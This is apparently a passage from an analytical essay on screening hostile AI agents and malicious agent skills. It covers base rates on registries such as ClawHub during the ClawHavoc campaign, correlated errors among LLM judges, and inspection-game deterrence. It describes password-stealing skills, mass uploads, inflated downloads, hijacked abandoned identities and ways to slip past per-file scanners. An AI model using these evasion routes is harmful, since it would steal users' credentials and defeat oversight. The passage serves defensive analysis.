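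Reviewing the alarms removes the need to subtract an estimate of the false ones. Zhao and colleagues sandboxed each of the 2,473 skills their scanner had flagged, examined the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the 66,157 skills scanned. The true share was about 1.0% if the scanner caught 95% of malicious skills, and 1.9% if it caught only half. Uncertainty about the detection rate therefore changes this estimate by about a factor of two, whereas subtraction can give a negative share.

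The other option is to examine a random sample thoroughly, whether or not the detector flagged its members. If 10 out of 10,000 turn out to be hostile, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A registry might be able to examine that many agents. An agent that meets 200 counterparts can't learn much from them, because at a base rate of 0.1% it will probably meet no hostile ones. It would have to rely on an estimate from a registry or on records pooled with other agents.

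A rough range for the base rate is often enough to act on. If the base rate is between 0.05% and 0.3%, an alarm from this detector has a precision between 5% and 23%. The agent can't tell where in that range the precision falls, but it knows the alarm is probably false.

### Hostile agents and hostile encounters

The share of agents that are hostile can differ greatly from the share of encounters that are with hostile agents. If hostile agents make k times as many contacts as benign ones, their share of encounters is

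kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If 1% of agents are hostile and each initiates contact 20 times as often as a benign agent, hostile agents account for 17% of incoming contacts. An agent that picks counterparts at random from a directory should use 1% as its base rate, while one that answers whoever contacts it should use 17%. A detector whose alarms have a precision of 50% at the 1% base rate has a precision of 95% at 17%.

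A few attackers can upload most of the malicious skills in a skill registry. Two publishers uploaded 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and two accounts were responsible for 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected. The share of publishers who were malicious was therefore probably much lower than the share of skills that were malicious.

Malicious skills' share of downloads can differ from their share of all skills, depending on how popular they are. *After the Party* reports that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads, while the least popular half received 19%. If 1% of skills were malicious and as popular as the average skill in the top tenth, they would account for 4.7% of downloads. If they were as popular as the average skill in the bottom half, they would account for 0.4%. TechRadar's *Experts warn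 malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that a single family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million downloads. However, download counts are poor evidence of the number of victims because attackers can inflate them.

### Which group's rate to use

Koehler's difficulty in choosing among several possible base rates is an example of what philosophers and statisticians call the reference class problem. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on another registry, skills.sh. Their three detectors for critical problems flagged none of the 100 popular skills, but the detector that flagged the most skills on ClawHub flagged 10.9% of them. Someone installing a popular skill from skills.sh would be wrong to use the ClawHub rate.

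The rate also depends on what counts as hostile. Of the 3,984 ClawHub skills in the same scan, 13.4% had at least one critical problem, but the researchers confirmed only 76, or 1.9%, as malicious. They did not have time to review every flagged skill, so 1.9% is a minimum.

A base rate estimated from a narrower group usually fits the case better. In a hypothetical registry, 0.16% of skills are malicious, and new publishers upload 10% of all skills but 80% of the malicious ones. The base rate is then 1.3% among new publishers' skills and 0.04% among established publishers' skills. If skill-vetter had its benchmark error rates in both groups, 16% of its alarms would be correct for new publishers and 0.5% for established ones.

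But narrower groups have fewer cases from which to estimate a rate. If a registry has seen 40 skills that come from new publishers, read passwords and contact an outside server, and one of them was malicious, the 95% interval for that group's rate runs from below 0.1% to 13%. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest group with enough data and treat anything else known about the counterpart as further evidence. The agent must not count the same fact twice. If its detector already gives higher scores to new publishers, also using their higher base rate will make it too suspicious of them.

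### ClawHavoc and the 20% figure

A base rate can also change within days. In early 2026, attackers flooded the ClawHub registry with skills that posed as useful tools and led users to install password-stealing software. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed, 335 of them apparently from one campaign.

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill took only one file and an account more than a week old, and the security company Antiy traced 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* (2026) describes an account that uploaded a new malicious skill every few minutes. At one every five minutes, a single account could upload 288 skills in a day. If the registry already held 2,857 skills, all benign, about 9% of its skills would then be malicious.

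The table compares estimates for ClawHub with the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed in two other registries. The last column gives the precision skill-vetter would have at each base rate if its error rates matched those on the benchmark.

| Estimate | Malicious skills | Skills in total | Share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two other registries, January | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% | 2% |
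| Koi Security, around 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% | 67% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3 February | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% | 22% |
| Bitdefender, early February | almost 900 | not given | nearly 20% | 79% |
| Koi Security, 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | 7.7% | 55% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 20 April | 627 | 66,157 | 0.95% | 12% |

The best-known figure, 20%, is the least reliable. In March 2026, Cisco wrote in a blog post announcing a security product that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, "roughly 20 percent of the entire registry". Cisco gave no source for the figure. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites the post for the 20%, while *SkillGate* (2026) pairs the same percentage with Antiy's count of 1,184. Another Cisco page uses Koi Security's 11.9% instead.

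Cisco's figure probably comes from Bitdefender, which reported a count of more than 800 and a share of nearly 20%. But Bitdefender attributed only about 300 of those skills to ClawHavoc. Its total may also include false alarms, because it came from an automated scan and Bitdefender analyzed only about 400 packages more closely. Koi Security counted 824 malicious skills after the registry had grown to more than 10,700, a share of 7.7%.

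Even so, the rate on ClawHub in February was probably far above 0.16%. The registry was small, so a few hundred malicious uploads raised the rate substantially. The same 824 skills would have been 0.8% of the collection that Liu and colleagues examined. ClawHub then grew rapidly, which lowered the malicious share, and removed most of the malicious skills. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 that Zhao and colleagues had confirmed were still identifiable there.

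An agent that used the January rate in February would have dismissed alarms that were probably true, and one that kept the February rate until summer would have believed too many false ones. A large change in the base rate is easier to detect than a low base rate. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 11.9%, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 12.7% of counterparts instead of 1.1%. The agent would notice this without knowing the exact false-alarm rate. It would still have to check some of the new alarms, because a popular new kind of benign agent could cause a similar jump.

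### How screening changes the base rate

Good screening may deter attackers and so lower the share of hostile agents, whereas a better medical test doesn't make a disease rarer. Suppose screening deters nine of the ten hostile agents in the opening example. Precision falls from 9% to 1%, although the detector is as good as before and the population is much safer. An operator who looked only at precision might switch the detector off, and the attackers would come back.

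Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to inspect and the other whether to break the rules. Let an attacker gain G if the attack succeeds and lose L if the screener catches it, and let q be the probability of being caught. Attacking pays when

(1 − q)G > qL, or q < G / (G + L)

The screener also has to decide whether to investigate an alarm, since doing so costs money. If an investigation costs $10 and prevents a loss of $1,000 whenever the alarm is true, it is worthwhile only when more than 1% of alarms are true. The screener therefore investigates every alarm when precision, the share of alarms that are true, is above 1%, and attackers give up. Below 1%, the screener stops investigating and attackers return. In equilibrium, precision is exactly 1%, and the screener investigates just enough alarms to make attackers indifferent between attacking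 and not attacking.

Precision in this equilibrium depends on the cost of an investigation and the loss it prevents, not on the quality of the detector. If precision is 1%, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate implies that about one agent in 9,800 is hostile. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% lowers that share to about one in 98,000 but leaves precision at 1%. The better detector therefore reduces both attacks and false alarms without changing precision.

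The model assumes that attackers know how good the screening is and lose something if they are caught. On ClawHub they lost almost nothing. When this loss, L, is close to zero, attacking is worthwhile unless the screener catches nearly every attempt, so a registry with a mediocre detector would deter hardly anyone. The registry could raise L by requiring a deposit that publishers lose if it finds their skill malicious. But if the registry took the deposit after every alarm, some benign publishers would lose theirs too. With a 1% false-alarm rate and a $100 deposit, each benign skill would cost its publisher $1 on average.

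Weak screening also attracts attackers. Bitdefender linked the influx of malicious skills to ClawHub's lack of automated checks. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the registry added scanning after the February reports and removed the early campaigns' skills or marked them as malicious. The malicious share was much lower by April, but removals and the registry's growth would have lowered it anyway, so the drop is weak evidence of deterrence. Unit 42 also found a few later malicious skills that had passed the new checks. Attackers who give up on one registry may move to another with weaker screening, raising the base rate there.

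### Is it fair to judge an agent by its group?

In the earlier example, an alarm about a new publisher's skill is about 30 times as likely to be believed as the same alarm about an established publisher's, even if the new publisher has done nothing wrong. The objection is that this penalizes the newcomer for what other newcomers did. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo where 499 of 1,000 spectators paid and the rest sneaked in. Any one spectator probably didn't pay, but it seems wrong for a court to order someone to pay on that basis alone.

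One reply to the objection that base rates judge an agent by its group is that a detector's error rates are also facts about groups. A judgement that ignores the base rate therefore still relies on group data, and it amounts to assuming that half of all counterparts are hostile. When few are, that assumption is much harsher on benign agents than using the actual share.

That reply works for the population as a whole, but it doesn't help members of a group with a high rate. The effect on them depends largely on what follows an alarm. A registry that reviews new publishers' skills more carefully delays them, while one that bans them because of the group's rate punishes benign publishers for others' attacks. The National Research Council made a similar distinction for failed polygraph tests. The definition of the group also matters, because a publisher can stop its skill from reading passwords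 it doesn't need, but a developer can't change where they were born. False alarms burden the people behind the software, so defining a group by nationality raises the same objection as Asher's use of religion in his search for terrorists.

Estimates of group rates can also be self-perpetuating. Imagine two groups in which 1% of agents are hostile, and a screener that examines half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. It will find hostile agents in 0.5% of the first group and 0.1% of the second, and may conclude that the first is five times as dangerous. Dividing by the number examined instead of by group size corrects this if the screener chose whom to examine at random. This correction is impossible for a group that the screener excludes altogether, because its members can't build a record. Letting some newcomers in for small, low-risk dealings would be fairer to them and would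 give the screener data to check whether its estimate is still right.

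## What a second check can and cannot repair

An agent that can't lower its detector's false-alarm rate can still test flagged counterparts again before it acts. In the opening example, 0.1% of counterparts were hostile, and the detector flagged 99% of them and 1% of benign ones. Suppose the agent runs a different test with the same error rates on the 110 flagged counterparts and refuses to deal only with those that fail both. If the tests err independently among hostile counterparts and among benign ones, their likelihood ratios multiply:

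odds after two alarms = 1/999 × 99 × 99 = 9.8

A second test raises precision from 9% to about 91%. It flags 9.8 of the 9.9 hostile counterparts on the list and only 1 of the 100 benign ones. Together, the two tests still catch 98% of hostile counterparts. A single test would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01% to do as well.

Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derived the number of positive results needed to reach a chosen precision:

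n = ln(target odds / odds before testing) / ln(d / f)

The answer has to be rounded up. In the example, two alarms are enough for 90% precision, and three for 95%.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

If the second test also flags half of the first test's false alarms, about 50 benign counterparts fail both tests, along with the 9.8 hostile ones, and precision is only 16%. This could happen even if the second test flags only 1% of benign counterparts in general, so the agent needs to know the test's false-alarm rate among those the first test has already flagged. For at least half of the final alarms to be true, that rate must be below about 10%.

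*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives a formula for this. The share of benign cases that fail both tests is

f₁f₂ + c

where c is the covariance of the two tests' false alarms, which is zero if they are independent. In the example, f₁f₂ is only 0.01%, so even a small covariance can account for most of the remaining false alarms.

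Tests often err on the same cases because they rely on the same evidence. If one scanner flags a benign skill for reading a password, another scanner that examines the same code may well flag the same line. Balayla warns that repeating a test may not give an independent observation and recommends using a different one. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* considers positive correlation more plausible than independence, and suggests trying a range of values for the correlation when nobody has measured it.

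Health authorities measure whether HIV tests share false positives. The World Health Organization recommends diagnosing HIV only after three different tests in a row are positive. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how 14 countries chose their tests. Each country ran several products on the same HIV-negative blood samples and looked for pairs that gave false positives on the same sample. Nine countries found at least one such pair. Three pairs shared false positives in Mali but not in Zambia, so a country could not rely on another's results to choose its tests.

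An operator could do the same by running several detectors on one set of benign agents from its own traffic. It would need a large set, because a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags only two or three agents in 230, the typical number of samples in the HIV studies.

### Shared errors between language models

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly in language models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. To express the loss of information, Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

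effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. The nine judges were worth only as much as 2.2 independent ones, and with the same correlation an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some questions were ambiguous. But Kohli found that questions that were hard for every judge explained only a small part of the shortfall.

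In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The table applies the correlations from this study to the false alarms in the opening example, assuming the two tests together still catch 98% of hostile counterparts.

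| Pair of judges | Correlation of errors | Benign counterparts that fail both tests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 91% |
| One leading model, one small open model | 0.07 | 8 | 55% |
| Two small open models | 0.21 | 22 | 31% |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 56 | 15% |

These precision figures are only illustrations, because the judges were not looking for hostile agents and erred far more than 1% of the time. But they show why a modest correlation matters for a detector with few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.56 makes shared false alarms 56 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

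Buying the second detector from another company may therefore achieve little. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found lower correlation across families in one dataset but not in another. Mixing leading models with small ones roughly doubled the number of effective votes, but a majority vote of the three leading models alone was still slightly more accurate.

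Some reported error correlations probably exaggerate how much models share faulty reasoning. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. But forecasters who all give an event a 10% chance will all have large errors if it happens, even if each reasoned well.

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had five models search computer logs for attacks. Of the distinct false alarms, 350 came from only one or two models, and just 19 came from four or more. Requiring four models to agree would therefore have removed most false alarms. Misleading names played a part in 18 of the 19 that would have remained. One involved a harmless scheduled task called "clear_logs", which sounded like an intruder hiding evidence.

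Changing a model's input may help more than changing the model. Anand and colleagues gave the models some of the same logs in two formats. Of 75 false alarms, only one occurred with both formats.

*Context Matters* uses new evidence for the second check. Two scanners had flagged 2,887 skills after examining each one in isolation. A language model then read part of the surrounding software project to see whether the suspicious behaviour fitted the project's purpose, and 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. This cost about one cent per skill.

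But nobody knows how many malicious skills the check cleared. If even 1% of the 2,872 skills it cleared were malicious, it missed about 29, more than the 15 it kept. Two reviewers examined 18 projects and judged them all benign, but 18 is too few to rule this out. An attacker could also write a harmless-looking project around a malicious skill.

### What each confirmation costs

Every required confirmation loses some true detections. The loss is small when each test catches 99% of hostile agents, but many agent detectors are much weaker. Bot-Mod caught 58% of malicious agents and flagged 7% of benign ones. At a base rate of 1%, requiring two independent tests with those error rates to both flag an agent would give a precision of 41% and catch 34% of hostile agents. Requiring three would raise precision to 85% but catch only 20%.

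Shared errors have one advantage, because requiring both tests to fire loses fewer hostile agents if the tests tend to catch the same ones. If each test catches 70% of hostile agents, requiring both to fire catches 49% when the tests are independent and 70% when they catch exactly the same agents.

An agent could instead flag a counterpart if either test is positive. In the opening example, this would catch nearly every hostile counterpart but reduce precision from 9% to 5%. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, compare such rules and point out that requiring two positive results doesn't mean giving everyone both tests. If the agent gives the second test only to counterparts flagged by the first, it runs about 10,110 tests instead of 20,000 and gets the same final result. The second test can therefore be slower or more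 expensive.

A second test can't recover hostile agents that the first one missed. This is why Wang and colleagues warn against relying on a simple chain of scanners. If a skill spreads password theft across several files, scanners that judge each file separately could all pass it.

Despite the lost detections, a second automatic test can help reviewers find more hostile agents when they have little time. Suppose a reviewer can investigate 20 alarms a day and always judges them correctly. If the detector raises 110 alarms a day, 10 of them true, a random 20 will include about 1.8 hostile agents. After an independent second test, 11 alarms remain, so the reviewer can investigate them all and find the remaining 9.8 hostile agents. If the second test repeats half of the false alarms, 60 alarms remain, and the reviewer finds about 3.3 hostile agents.

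### How long to wait before acting

A second check also takes time, during which a hostile agent can do more harm. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) studied this problem in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* and proposed waiting-time policies, which specify how long an operator should wait after an alarm before acting.

They calculated the optimal waiting time with stochastic dynamic programming, a method for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. Because the optimal policy is often hard to use in practice, they also derived a simpler, myopic policy, which does not plan far ahead. In their simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one. It also performed better than common alternatives, including m-strike policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms.

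Suppose 9% of the counterparts that trigger an alarm are hostile, and wrongly excluding a benign one costs an agent $100 in lost business. Excluding a counterpart immediately after an alarm has an expected cost of $91. If the agent instead waits one round and excludes the counterpart only after a second alarm, it avoids nearly all of that cost but has a 9% chance of suffering another round of harm. Waiting is better if a hostile counterpart can do less than about $1,000 of harm in that round.

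Waiting for another round helps only if that round brings new evidence. If a permanent quirk in a benign counterpart's software caused the alarm, the alarm will probably recur however long the agent waits.

### Changing the base rate, the threshold or the response

An agent can also raise precision by changing whom it screens. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 counterparts have verified identities, and only 1 of the 10 hostile ones is among them. If the agent screens only the other 2,000, the base rate rises from 0.1% to 0.45% and precision from 9% to 31%. False alarms fall from 100 to 20, but the hostile counterpart with a verified identity is never screened. Screening only counterparts that ask for payment details also raises precision if hostile agents are more common among them.

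A good track record also lowers the probability that a counterpart is hostile. If a hostile agent visibly misbehaves in 10% of its dealings, it has a 0.5% chance of completing 50 without incident. Fifty clean dealings therefore divide the odds of hostility by about 200. But they don't lower the odds that the counterpart is a hostile agent that behaves well until someone trusts it with a large payment.

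A stricter threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. Suppose the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for hostile and benign agents. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01% increases precision to 89% but lowers the detection rate to 82%. Adding an independent second test instead achieves slightly higher precision and still catches 98% of hostile agents.

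The loss can be smaller in practice. Anand and colleagues normally counted only findings that a model rated highly suspicious. When they also counted medium ratings, most models raised more false alarms and often found no more attacks, so the stricter threshold had lost few detections.

Limited, reversible responses leave precision unchanged but reduce the cost of each false alarm. In the waiting example, excluding a flagged counterpart cost $100 and made sense only if it prevented about $1,000 of harm. If holding a payment for an hour would prevent the same harm and cost a benign counterpart $1, the harm only has to exceed about $10. But if the agent can't learn more about the counterpart during that hour, the hold will only postpone the theft.

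### Cheap identities and harmful first encounters

Several of these methods fail if an attacker can easily create new identities. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million registered agents, but Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced them to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 agents each.

If a detector catches 99% of hostile agents and judges each identity independently, an attacker with 88 identities has a 59% chance of getting at least one past it. Requiring two such independent tests to flag an identity before excluding it raises the chance to 83%. Using many identities helps the attacker less if all 88 run the same software, because the detector will probably flag it each time.

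Exclusion and suspension also become ineffective, since the attacker can return under another name. Clean records are still informative if they are hard to fake, but many are easy to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where clients can leave feedback about AI agents. According to measurements cited in *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98% of feedback on three networks included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. One top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

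*AgentValve* proposes limiting the total credit that honest agents extend to a group of connected accounts, so an attacker cannot gain more credit by creating more accounts within the group.

A community can also make newcomers earn trust. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) modelled a large population whose members can change identities and sometimes make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members, which makes starting again under a new name unattractive. They proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. Benign newcomers are therefore treated poorly because identities are easy to replace, even when everyone knows that most newcomers are benign.

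Attackers may also take over an identity that already has a good record. *Context Matters* found 121 skills whose registry entries pointed to seven abandoned project addresses that a stranger could have claimed. One had 2,032 downloads, and anyone who claimed its address could have replaced its contents while keeping its place in the registry.

Waiting for more alarms, building a track record and suspending a counterpart afterwards all fail when the full harm can happen in the first encounter. A malicious skill with access to all of a user's files can steal every password the first time it runs. The check has to come before installation, or the user has to restrict what the skill can reach. Running every new skill without access to passwords would protect the user even if no detector raised an alarm, but benign skills that need a password would not work.
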